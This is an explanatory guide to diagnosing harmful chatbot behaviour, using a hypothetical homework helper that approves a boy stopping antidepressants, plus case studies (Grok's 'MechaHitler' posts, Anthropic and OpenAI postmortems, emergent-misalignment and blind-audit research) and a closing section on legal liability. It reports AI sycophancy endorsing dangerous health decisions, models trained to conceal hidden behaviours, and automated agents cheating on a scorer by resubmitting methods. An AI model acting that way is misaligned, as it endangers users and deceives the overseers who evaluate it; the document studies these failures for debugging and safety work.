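If the nurse objects, her warning has to pass through her supervisor, the supplier's account manager and the company's data team before it reaches the evaluator. If each takes two working days to pass it on, the evaluator hears after six, but the update is due out in three. A contract can shorten that route by letting any rater or tester directly contact a named person at the AI company who can delay the launch, with a copy to the supplier. It can also require a written answer within one working day.

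The contract would also have to protect her. Confidentiality clauses should not stop her from describing a dangerous reply to the company or a regulator, and the supplier should not be able to drop her for doing so in good faith. Fear of reprisal is common enough that the xAI workers who spoke to Business Insider asked for anonymity. Her warnings would be more useful if the contract also required every task to state the users' age group, paid for extra time on long transcripts, provided the injury button, and required that the company receive the objections as well as the averages. The supplier's fee should not depend on a good result or on the launch date.

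SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a trade-press commentary, proposes contract terms for warning customers about defects in the test rather than the model. The evaluator would keep a dated record of every run, including the version of the test environment, its internet settings, and the model and safeguards tested. If it found a serious defect in a test configuration, it would have to notify every customer whose tests had used that configuration, even if the defect was found in someone else's test. Those customers could then ask which of their past runs the defect had affected.

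These proposals are new, and it isn't yet clear how many suppliers would accept them. They would matter most to small buyers like the six-person homework company, which could not search 141,006 runs on its own as Anthropic could. If the company learned in October that its supplier had used adult accounts in August, it would need the supplier's records to find out whether anyone had tested the version its pupils were using.

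## How do engineers trace unwanted behaviour to a prompt or to product code?

Suppose the boy's mother finds his conversation and sends the homework company a screenshot of his message about antidepressants and the reply that calls his decision mature. The founder has to find out which layer of the product caused that reply.

Many developers would start by guessing. In *Prompts Are Programs Too! Understanding How Developers Build Software Containing Prompts* (2024), an interview study, six participants described trying random changes to a prompt until the fault seemed to go away. But when replies vary from run to run, a fault can seem to go away by luck. Engineers can instead test one possible cause at a time, a slower method mostly borrowed from ordinary software.

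### From a screenshot to a repeatable failure

Google's *Effective Troubleshooting*, a guide for engineers who run large online services, recommends first limiting the damage, while preserving logs and other evidence, and then looking for the cause. The founder could restore an older prompt that evening, or have ordinary software answer any mention of medication with advice to call a doctor.

She then needs the exact failing case, and the screenshot shows only a small part of it. She also needs the whole conversation, the system prompt in use that day, any notes from the product's memory, the filter results, the model and app versions, and the server that handled the request. She can recover most of this only if the product code saved it at the time.

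Next she sends the same input to the public build, the version pupils use. Staff often use a newer build with experimental features, which may not have the fault. She runs the conversation 100 times, and the helper approves of the boy's plan in 12 of them. If it had approved in none, the true rate could still have been as high as 3%, or her setup could have differed from his.

With a failure rate of 12%, one good reply before a change and one bad reply after it prove very little, because the founder would see that sequence about one time in ten even if the change had no effect. *Debugging Flaky Tests using Spectrum-based Fault Localization* (2023) describes the same problem in ordinary software, where developers investigate an intermittent failure and mostly find that their changes did not cause it. The founder should therefore compare failure rates over many runs. *Promptware Engineering*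 (2025) adds that developers should keep everything else they recorded fixed while they edit the prompt.

### Narrowing the search

The founder first asks the model's developer for the same dated version of the model throughout her tests. If the developer updates the model halfway through, she can't tell whether her own changes made the difference. She then replays the conversation, changing one layer at a time, for example by emptying the system prompt, removing the memory notes, or turning off the filters.

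A fault may also affect only some users, so engineers compare failure rates by app version, region and hardware type. Complaints alone can mislead them because users in different regions ask different things. Engineers can avoid that problem by sending the same stored conversations to every type of server.

Engineers can also search the change log, a dated list of everything the company has altered. Suppose the August version handles the conversation well, the October version doesn't, and the company made 32 changes in between. The founder applies 16 of them to the August version. If the fault appears, she searches those 16, and otherwise she searches the other 16. After five tests, each halving the list, she has found the change that caused the fault.

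*Yesterday, my program worked. Today, it does not. Why?* (Zeller, 1999) describes a program that automates this search. A new release of a programming tool had changed 178,000 lines of code and no longer worked properly with Zeller's own software. The program found the responsible change within a few hours. It also handles two changes that cause a failure only together. Each half of the changes can then pass when tested separately, so the program keeps one half applied while it searches the other. When a mixture of old and new code doesn't run at all, which Zeller considers the main practical difficulty, the program tries smaller groups of changes.

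Each step is less reliable because replies vary randomly. If a faulty version fails 12% of the time, there is a 28% chance that ten runs will show no failure and the founder will search the wrong half. Fifty runs reduce that chance to about 0.2%.

### Why removing one line can mislead

The founder can save time by tracing a more common symptom. The helper approves of the boy's plan in only 12 of 100 runs, but it fails to tell him to speak to his doctor in 98. With an empty system prompt, it fails to tell him in only 2, so something in the prompt is responsible.

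The prompt's three lines tell the model to be encouraging, stick to schoolwork, and keep replies under sixty words. She tries an ablation, removing one line at a time, and nothing much changes. She then runs all eight combinations of the lines.

| Lines in the prompt | Replies without advice to see a doctor, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Encouraging | 3 |
| Schoolwork | 96 |
| Sixty words | 97 |
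| Encouraging + schoolwork | 97 |
| Encouraging + sixty words | 96 |
| Schoolwork + sixty words | 98 |
| All three | 98 |

The schoolwork line and the sixty-word line are redundant causes. Either is enough to keep the advice out, so removing only one does not bring it back. The line about encouragement looks the most suspicious but has almost no effect on this symptom. If the founder had tested only single removals, she might have concluded that the prompt was not the cause and blamed the model.

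Redundancy also affects tools that trace a model's answer to its source. *ContextCite* (2024) describes a tool that removes sentences from the text a model receives and measures how the reply changes. The study warns that when many sources contain the same information, the reply may not change unless all of them are removed. The reply may also stay the same because the model already knows the information. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether removing a passage reveals which source a claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the method scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models.

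Small samples add to the uncertainty. One example in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) used a prompt containing an arithmetic problem and an instruction to report a smaller number than the model calculated. The model gave the correct answer in all five samples with the instruction and in all five without it. Seeing no change in five samples is still compatible with a true rate of change as high as 45%.

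Running every combination soon becomes impractical, since a prompt with just 20 lines has over a million. *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* (2026) tested four components using eight of the 16 possible combinations, chosen so that the effect of each component would not be mixed up with the effects of pairs. For agents with many add-ons, even testing every pair is impractical. *Instruction Bleed* (2026) calculates that OpenClaw, an agent system with more than 10,000 community-written add-on skills, has over 50 million pairs, and recommends testing a sample.

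For an ordinary prompt, the founder could try removing each line from the full prompt, one at a time, and adding each line alone to an empty one. Removing lines finds those that cause the fault only in combination, and adding them finds those that cause it on their own. A 20-line prompt takes 42 versions, including the full and empty prompts. These tests would still miss some faults, such as one that occurs when any two of three lines are present.

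The founder rewrites the two lines she found so that a pupil's health takes priority over schoolwork and length. She runs the conversation again and checks that the approving replies have gone too, since they may have a different cause. She also repeats her older tests, because *Promptware Engineering* warns that one fix can introduce new faults. Finally, she restores the old lines in a private copy of the product. If the fault returns with them and disappears when she removes them, she has good evidence that they caused it. Google acknowledges that engineers often can't prove a cause this way in a live system and have to settle for probable causes.

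### Grok's sixteen hours

On 8 July 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" in public posts on the social network X. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) summarises the explanation xAI published four days later. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the code that prepares requests for Grok added a set of old instructions. The update was live for 16 hours.

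According to xAI, staff saw the replies on the morning of 8 July and ran ablations that singled out three instructions to Grok: be blunt and "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct"; reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering; and reply like a human and keep the post engaging. xAI said these instructions made Grok put engagement ahead of its core values and reinforce hate speech already in a thread. The company deleted them and tested the fix by replaying the posts that had triggered the replies.

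xAI says it tests each new model first alone, then with the bot's prompt and tools. The July update changed only the text the model received, not the model itself. If only a new model triggers the full tests, an update like this can reach users without them. In its explanation, xAI didn't say whether the update went through any of these tests, or whether users noticed the problem before staff did. Because the posts were public, users had at least as good a chance as staff of noticing it first.

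Some evidence supports xAI's account. Gold's *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* reports that users could still talk to Grok privately after xAI froze its public account. xAI said the fault had affected no other service that used its models, as one would expect if the cause was in the public bot's code. But xAI published no failure rates from its ablations, so outsiders can't tell whether any one line was enough to cause the behaviour or all three were necessary.

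xAI's explanation also leaves some things unclear. On 9 July, NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) linked the behaviour to an update over the previous weekend, before the one xAI blamed. Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted, so mirroring users' posts doesn't easily explain them. Earlier explanations differed too. According to PolitiFact (2025), Grok's replies attributed the behaviour to "an earlier model iteration", while Elon Musk said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A chatbot's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, because the chatbot usually can't inspect the code around it.

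The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* called the explanation a "flimsy excuse" and traced the episode to Musk's efforts to build his politics into the model. It noted that the revised prompt still encouraged politically incorrect claims if evidence supported them. This criticism is compatible with xAI's finding, because the ablations may correctly identify what triggered the behaviour without explaining why Grok responded to instructions to be blunt and engaging by praising Hitler, when another model might only have been rude.

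The name "MechaHitler" soon reappeared, this time through web search. When users asked the newer Grok 4 for its surname, it found a viral meme about the July posts and gave that name, according to xAI's statement quoted by Willison (2025). A test that checked only for the deleted instructions would not have caught this. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025) reports that xAI changed the prompt again on 15 July.

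### Three bugs that looked like one

Anthropic's two published investigations cover cases where answers got worse, often in programming, and report no injuries. The same method applies to harmful answers, because it only requires a way to tell a good reply from a bad one. For example, an engineer can check whether a reply approves of stopping medication instead of whether its code runs. But harmful replies are usually rarer, so each step needs more runs.

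In August 2025, three faults in the systems that serve Claude overlapped. According to Anthropic, the first began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to its Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests went to the wrong servers. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so one user could have repeated problems while another noticed nothing.

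The second fault put stray Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third was the compiler bug that sometimes removed the most probable token. Anthropic had noticed this problem in December 2024 and added a workaround. In August, engineers fixed what they thought was the root cause and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding a deeper bug. Switching debugging tools on or off changed that bug's behaviour and could make it disappear while engineers were looking for it.

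Users noticed the problem first and began complaining in early August, but their complaints looked like normal variation, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. When complaints jumped on 29 August, engineers didn't immediately connect them to that day's traffic change, which looked harmless. Google recommends looking at recent changes early in a search, but a large service may make many changes in a day.

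Anthropic had used benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks and releases to small groups. It later concluded that its evaluations were too noisy and did not measure the problems users reported. Such a fault can barely change the average. In an invented example, 10% of answers are normally poor, but 30% are poor on the wrong servers. If 0.8% of requests go there, the overall rate rises only to 10.16%. By the usual formula for comparing two groups, detecting that rise would take about 556,000 answers from before the fault began and as many from afterwards. Comparing the two types of server directly would take about 59 answers from each.

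Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when engineers can read users' conversations, especially unreported ones, so the engineers often could not examine the failures they needed to reproduce. The homework company would face a harder problem, because its users are children and the boy had no reason to report a reply he liked. It could ask families for permission to examine a reported conversation, or have a program replay flagged conversations without showing them to staff. Anthropic promised to build tools that help engineers investigate complaints without weakening privacy.

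Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4, but they removed the suspect code there as a precaution. That was sensible for users, but it did not show whether the bug had ever affected that model.

### A default, a cache and a word limit

For about six weeks in March and April 2026, users of Claude Code complained about its quality. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the software around the model.

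| Change | When it was live | Effect | Why testing didn't prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March to 7 April | Faster but less capable answers | Tests showed a slight drop, which Anthropic accepted |
| Clearing of old reasoning after an idle hour | 26 March to 10 April | Forgetful, repetitive behaviour | The bug affected only resumed sessions, and other changes hid it from staff |
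| Word limits in the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | Worse programming | The tests before release were too narrow |

Anthropic deliberately lowered the default because long reasoning had sometimes made the program appear frozen. Its tests detected the drawback, but the company misjudged how much users would mind. It announced the change within the program and made the setting easier to find, yet most people kept the default.

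The second change contained a bug. To save work, Claude Code was supposed to clear old reasoning once when a user returned after an hour away. Instead, it cleared earlier reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. Claude still had a record of its actions but gradually lost the reasoning behind them. The bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software test, and use by staff. An unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning also hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tested public builds. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

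In April, Anthropic added a line to the prompt that limited text between actions to 25 words and final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem. Engineers then removed lines from the prompt and ran broader evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Anthropic says the line caused harm "in combination with other prompt changes". It has promised to run broad evaluations on every change to the prompt and to keep testing it with lines removed. If it removes only one line at a time, it could still miss redundant causes like the two in the homework helper's prompt.

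Anthropic's staff and tests could not at first reproduce the problems users were reporting, and the company credits those reports with allowing it to find and fix them. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files. She found that Claude had shifted from researching a problem first towards editing straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Her findings closely fit the three causes Anthropic identified, though the company's report doesn't confirm all her claims.

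Some users doubted Anthropic's account of why it made the changes. One commenter suspected that the company had cleared old reasoning to save money rather than time. That motive would affect how much people trust Anthropic, but it wouldn't change the bug. A Reddit user challenged the diagnosis more seriously, reporting that the length instructions were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them. One user's report can't settle the matter, but comparing the full prompt before and after the fix would.

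### When no single cause turns up

An investigation may find only several small faults. In autumn 2025, users complained that OpenAI's programming tool Codex was getting worse. OpenAI's *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) describes how a team spent a week testing possible explanations one by one. All employees began using the same setup as outside users, and engineers removed more than 60 switches for optional features so that less could differ between users.

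The team found no single large fault that explained the complaints. It tested each type of hardware and stopped using some older machines that did slightly worse. It traced sudden changes of language to a bug affecting fewer than 0.25% of sessions. Engineers also found two extra line breaks in the text sent to the model, but concluded that they did no harm. They tested two months of prompt changes and found that those did no harm either.

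The search missed at least one fault. Fitch (2026), an outside developer, reports that a Codex release of 1 October 2025 stopped passing certain settings to the programs it started, which could make those programs run much more slowly. He sent OpenAI the cause and a way to reproduce the fault on 8 January 2026, and OpenAI merged a fix the next day. OpenAI's tests of Codex versions may have missed the fault if the test machines didn't need those settings.

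If a long search finds nothing wrong in the prompt or the code, the problem is more likely to be in the model itself. An engineer can test that more directly by giving the model the boy's conversation without the system prompt, the memory notes or any of the product's own software. If the model still approves of his plan as often as before, the fault probably arose in training.

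## How do engineers trace unwanted behaviour to training?

Suppose the founder gives the bare model the boy's conversation, and it still approves of his plan in 12 of 100 runs. She can't investigate much further, because she rents the model and has no access to its training data. She can switch her pupils back to an older version and send the developer the conversation and the failure rate. The developer's engineers then have to find the cause, and her method of removing one thing at a time will be of little help to them.

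A prompt has perhaps twenty lines, and engineers can test it without one of them in minutes. Training involves millions of examples and several reward signals, and each example may have only a tiny effect. To test a suspected cause properly, engineers have to retrain the model without it, which can take weeks and cost a great deal for a large model. Testing ten suspected causes one at a time takes ten training runs, and testing every pair takes another 45. Engineers therefore gather other evidence first, and often they never retrain the model to confirm the cause.

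### Goblins

In November 2025, after GPT-5.1 came out, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times in its replies asked colleagues to include those words in the check. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%. The words were harmless and the company wasn't alarmed, but its account describes the later search for the cause in unusual detail, and the same method could be used to trace a dangerous habit.

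GPT-5.4 brought a bigger rise, and this time OpenAI looked at where the goblins appeared. Users could choose a personality for ChatGPT, and one of them, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. The other 97.5% of responses produced the remaining 33.3%, so the ratio of mentions per response was:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) = 26.7 / 0.34 ≈ 78

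Nerdy responses therefore mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses. Something other than training could explain the difference, since the prompt itself encouraged whimsy and people who choose a nerdy assistant may ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI's engineers then used Codex to compare replies the model had written during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with replies to the same tasks that didn't. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality gave higher scores to the replies with those words in 76.2% of the datasets they audited. Differences between users can't explain this result, because both groups of replies answered the same tasks.

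The reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but the model also mentioned goblins without it. The engineers tracked both conditions during training and found that mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in each. For example, if the rate with the prompt tripled from 1% to 3%, the rate without it might triple from 0.02% to 0.06%. OpenAI thinks this can get worse when developers fine-tune a model on its own replies, as they often do. Replies containing a rewarded tic become training examples, so the model learns the tic more thoroughly and repeats it more often in the next batch of replies. The fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 contained many mentions of goblins and gremlins. It also contained suspiciously many mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

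OpenAI measured the clustering, the reward's preference, the parallel rise and the creatures in the data. From these it inferred that the reward had started the habit and that training had spread it to other replies. OpenAI reports no experiment in which engineers trained the same model with and without the Nerdy reward, and the 76.2% figure shows how often the reward favoured creatures but not by how much. The inference is still a good one, because a general fashion for goblins on the internet, for instance, would have affected all the personalities more evenly. OpenAI published less evidence for its explanation of GPT-4o's flattery, which it also attributed to a reward signal.

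OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had already begun training. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did. Employees noticed as soon as they tried it in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex's prompt. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which bans mention of the six creatures and all other animals unless they are clearly relevant to the request.

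A habit of approving of users' plans could spread through training in the same way, but it would be harder to trace than mentions of goblins, which a simple program can count. Finding replies that praise a bad medical decision takes a grader, which will miss some and wrongly flag others.

### Data that was missing, and data that should have been

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 describes early versions of the model that obeyed harmful system prompts. When a prompt told the model to help sell sham medical products through an advice app, these versions complied in almost every case. While investigating, staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained harmful system prompts. Anthropic doubts that this was the only cause, and it had to make several kinds of changes to training before the final model complied as rarely as previous models.

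Another early version sometimes referred to "Jones Foods", a fictional company from one of Anthropic's own experiments. About 150,000 published transcripts from that experiment had ended up in the pre-training data, without the system prompts that explained the fiction. The invented name led staff almost directly to the source, whereas a reply such as "that sounds like a mature decision" contains no such name to search for. Staff then trained the model to answer the experiment's prompts as an older, unaffected model would, which removed most but not all of the behaviour. Anthropic caught both faults before launch.

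### Estimating which examples taught a behaviour

Training-data attribution methods rank training examples by how much each contributed to a behaviour. The best-known methods, called influence functions, give an example a high score if the small adjustment it makes to the model's internal numbers also makes the unwanted reply more likely. Influence functions require a lot of computation for large models, and *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) cites several studies that found them fragile and inaccurate on such models.

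In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) tried a method that takes less computing power on a real fault in OLMo 2, an open model with public training data. The model normally refused a harmful request, but it complied about 7% of the time if the user added a harmless instruction such as "no more than 50 words". The fault appeared during a stage of fine-tuning that used 378,341 pairs of replies, with one reply in each pair marked as preferred.

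The researchers took a saved copy of the model from before that stage. They fed it a harmful reply and a harmless one to the same kind of request and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. Subtracting one set from the other gives a direction that runs from harmless to harmful, and they averaged this over 150 prompts. They then calculated a direction for every training pair, from the rejected reply to the preferred one. The score for each pair is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

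score = (behaviour direction · pair direction) / (length of behaviour direction × length of pair direction)

A score near 1 means the pair pushes the model towards the fault, and a score near −1 means it pushes the model away from it. To check the ranking, the researchers changed the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs, about 8% of the total, and retrained the model. They also changed 30,000 random pairs for comparison. Before these changes, the rate of harmful replies was 7.63%.

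| Change before retraining | Harmful replies, 30,000 random pairs | Harmful replies, 30,000 top-ranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the pairs | 6.67% | 2.86% |
| Switch which reply is preferred | 4.96% | 1.66% |

Removing the top-ranked pairs helped far more than removing random ones, which is good evidence that they contributed to the fault. The result for switching is harder to interpret because switching random pairs also cut the rate by about a third. Switching also lowered the model's score on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%.

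In most of the top-ranked pairs, the request was harmful, and the preferred reply complied while the rejected one refused. Twenty models had written the replies and GPT-4o had graded them, so the fault came from an automated grader's preferences. Xiao and Aranguri estimate that ranking all the pairs costs about $30, compared with $320 for a method based on the adjustments and $500 for having a model rate each reply's toxicity. Both of the more expensive methods did better than the $30 method when the researchers removed only 3,000 pairs. The study covers one fault in one family of models, partly because each check required rerunning that entire fine-tuning stage.

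Engineers need to retrain the model as part of this work. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes that estimates of the training data's influence can correspond only weakly to what happens when someone changes that data.

The ranking may be least reliable in reinforcement learning, where the goblins arose. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) taught a small model to answer the nonsense word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" by giving extra reward to known replies, then tested whether attribution methods could find those replies. The methods appeared to do well, at more than four times the rate expected by chance, but ranking the training steps by the size of their adjustments, ignoring the behaviour, did as well or better in two of three trials. The methods had found the steps in which the model learned something, not the replies that taught it "QZXBT". This is a small study by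 one independent researcher, but it suggests why OpenAI's plainer approach of comparing rewards for replies to the same task was sensible.

### Looking for a persona inside the model

Researchers can look at what training changed inside the model instead of searching the data. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied how training on one narrow kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice about car maintenance, it suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Training on wrong health advice had a similar effect, and subtle errors led to slightly more bad behaviour than obvious ones.

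To find the cause, they compared the model before and after the bad training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate "features", each of which tends to respond to a recognisable theme. The comparison has four steps:

1. Run both versions on prompts that bring out the bad behaviour, and record how active each feature is.
2. Rank the features by how much their activity increased. This cut 2.1 million features to 1,000 candidates.
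3. Turn each candidate up in the original model and see whether it misbehaves, then turn it down in the damaged model and see whether it improves. This left ten features.
4. Read the texts that activate each of the ten most strongly, to work out what it represents.

The most powerful of the ten features responded to what the researchers called a "toxic persona". In step 3, changing this feature changed the behaviour, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* also reports the reverse pattern, in which features linked to a helpful assistant weaken after training on bad advice. In a model damaged by training on insecure computer code, only about 200 good examples were needed to remove the misbehaviour that the tests could detect.

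Those tests used 44 prompts and counted only replies that were malicious or promoted something illegal or unethical. A warm reply that praises the boy's decision might not count and might not involve a toxic persona.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) investigated where such features come from. They searched a million web documents for those that best matched the features in four open models, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. As Nautiyal points out, this shows a correlation. Nobody has yet removed these stories from the training data and retrained a model to test whether they cause the features.

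Anthropic's persona vectors suit a trait that engineers can already name, such as flattery. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that the method needs only a description of the trait. The model produces some replies that show it and some that don't, and the vector is the difference between the averages:

persona vector = average activation with the trait − average activation without it

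Engineers can weaken the trait by subtracting a multiple of this vector while the model is running, or use the vector to track how strongly the trait appears. According to Xiao and Aranguri, earlier work also found that these vectors predict how a training dataset will shift a model's personality. A developer could in principle use such a vector to screen new ratings for flattery before training on them.

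Most of this work is still research, but some has entered testing before launch. Anthropic tried features and related methods as "practical tools" in its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6. In one case, the model had refused a safety research task and given an odd reason, which staff suspected was a cover story. Features for harmful requests were already active when the model had processed only the user's message, and Anthropic found no separate sign of deceit in the refusal. It concluded that the model really had treated the task as harmful. Explaining one reply this way is a much smaller task than finding the training data responsible.

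### Blind audits

Developers have to notice a behaviour before they can trace it. In a blind audit, one team plants a hidden behaviour in a model, and an investigator who doesn't know what it is tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used 56 such models, each with one of 14 behaviours, including flattery and secret political loyalties, and each trained not to admit to it. The investigator was an AI agent that could submit ten guesses after each investigation and succeeded if any was right.

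The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations using ordinary conversation alone. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings of text for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools for examining the model's internals did worse on average, and one of them, meant to make the model more honest, reduced success to 22.3%. The agents often didn't use a tool enough or couldn't separate useful evidence from noise. Results also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, so the percentages may not apply to faults that arise by accident.

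The agent's success also depended on the type of behaviour. By chatting, it found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a habit of deferring to users in only 17. When it could instead read summaries of longer test conversations held by a separate program, it found the deference in 41. This is encouraging for anyone looking for the boy's problem, which also shows up best in long conversations.

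Auditing agents are the closest of these tools to routine use. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that the company built for its assessment of the Claude 4 models. The agent holds hundreds of probing conversations at once, and it found seven of ten planted behaviours. Such an audit can show what a model does, but engineers still have to find out why.

### Repair without a diagnosis

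Automated researchers try to fix unwanted behaviour without first searching for its cause. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 ten known failures to fix, including sycophancy and deception. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained a small model for about 30 minutes and received a score from a separate program. It kept trying for up to 48 hours. For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a test that the agents had never seen.

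The researchers also collected ideas from 28 people with experience in AI safety, who each had up to eight hours. On the seven failures these people worked on, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents because only they could test and revise their methods, and because their result was the best of roughly 150 noisy scores.

About 2.4% of the 1,601 methods involved cheating. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by chance. A human team under pressure to launch could do the same with an evaluation that can block the launch, by rerunning it until the model passes.

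In a trial closer to real use, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, and with only about 2,400 examples, the model scored 65% on a test covering the ten failures, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that the result covers only those ten failures.

The agents need an existing test to improve against. If the developer has no test for approval of medical decisions late in a long conversation, the agents can't work on that behaviour, and they may do harm in areas nobody measures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns of a worse outcome, in which neither people nor agents notice errors in the automated work, and the developer is confident in a model that is still faulty.

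### When a patch will do

OpenAI's goblin instruction was a reasonable patch. The fault was harmless, anyone could see whether the instruction worked, and the company had already removed the suspected cause from later training. Retraining GPT-5.5 to fix it would have been a waste. However, the instruction was in Codex's prompt, so it did not affect other products built on the same model, a limit that would matter more for a dangerous fault.

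Patching the boy's problem without knowing its cause is acceptable if waiting would be more dangerous and engineers can test the patch directly. An instruction never to endorse stopping medication without a doctor could go live that evening, while retraining might take weeks. If the model's previous version doesn't have the fault, restoring that version is usually safer than adding an instruction.

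The test has to cover more than the case that prompted the patch. OpenAI's investigation started with goblins and later extended to pigeons, and a model that approves of stopping antidepressants may also approve of skipping insulin. Someone who hasn't seen the patch should write the new cases, and many of them should be long conversations. Even 1,000 conversations without a failure can't rule out a failure rate of nearly 0.3%. For advice that could kill someone, that rate may be too high to justify ending the search for the cause.

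A patch can also hide the evidence engineers need, as Anthropic's workaround for its missing-token problem did for months. The developer should therefore give each patch an owner and a review date, and rerun the conversations that originally failed on every new model with the patch switched off.

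## Who is legally responsible when a harmful flaw reaches users?

By the time the patch is released, the boy has already stopped taking his antidepressants, and within two weeks he is in hospital. His mother sues the homework company and the developer whose model it rents. To win damages, she has to prove that the reply was bad, that her son was injured, that the reply and the injury are linked, and that the law should hold these companies responsible.

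Courts have decided very little about cases like hers, though the rules she would rely on are much older than chatbots. Most of what is known about chatbot lawsuits comes from complaints, which contain one side's allegations, and from early rulings in which a judge assumes the allegations are true and decides only whether the case can continue.

### Three claims about one reply

Negligence means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a comparison. A defendant should take a precaution if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of injury (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

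B < P × L

Suppose 400 pupils a year tell the homework helper that they are stopping their medication. Its replies are approving in 12% of cases, and one approval in fifty leads to a hospital stay that costs $50,000. The expected loss is 400 × 0.12 × 0.02 × $50,000, or $48,000 a year. If a few hundred long test conversations and a better prompt would have cost $5,000, skipping them looks careless. Courts rarely do this arithmetic, but they also weigh the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it.

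It would help the founder only a little to argue that no other homework company tests long conversations either. In *The T.J. Hooper*, a 1932 case, Hand held a tug owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because its two tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, but Hand thought a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

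A design defect claim is about the product rather than the company's conduct. Under the risk-utility test, which many states use, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and not using it made the product unreasonably dangerous. The court weighs the likelihood and severity of the injury against the cost of the alternative and any usefulness the product would lose.

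The founder has already done the work the mother would need to do to show an alternative design. She found that two lines of the prompt caused the helper to leave out advice to see a doctor, and she rewrote them to put health first while keeping the helper focused on homework. If the rewrite passed her tests, it is a cheap alternative that leaves the product almost as useful. A filter that blocked every mention of medicine would be a weaker example, because it would also block a biology essay.

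California, where many of the ChatGPT cases are pending, also lets plaintiffs argue that a product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under its version of the risk-utility test, once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, which would be difficult without test results.

For a failure to warn claim, the mother must show that the company knew or should have known of a danger that users wouldn't recognise, and that a proper warning would have made a difference. A notice that the helper "can make mistakes" doesn't cover its tendency to become more agreeable after several hours. OpenAI publicly acknowledged a similar weakness in 2025, so a company launching a chatbot in 2026 would struggle to argue that it couldn't have known of the risk. The developer might answer that it warned the homework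 company and reasonably relied on it to protect pupils. A system card that reports the weakness would support that defence, although a fifteen-year-old pupil will not have read it.

### A product, a service or speech?

Which claim the mother can bring depends partly on whether the law treats a chatbot as a product or a service. If it's a product, she may be able to use strict liability, under which a company can owe damages even if it was careful. If it's a service, she will usually have to prove negligence. The First Amendment to the US Constitution may block either claim if the chatbot's reply is protected speech.

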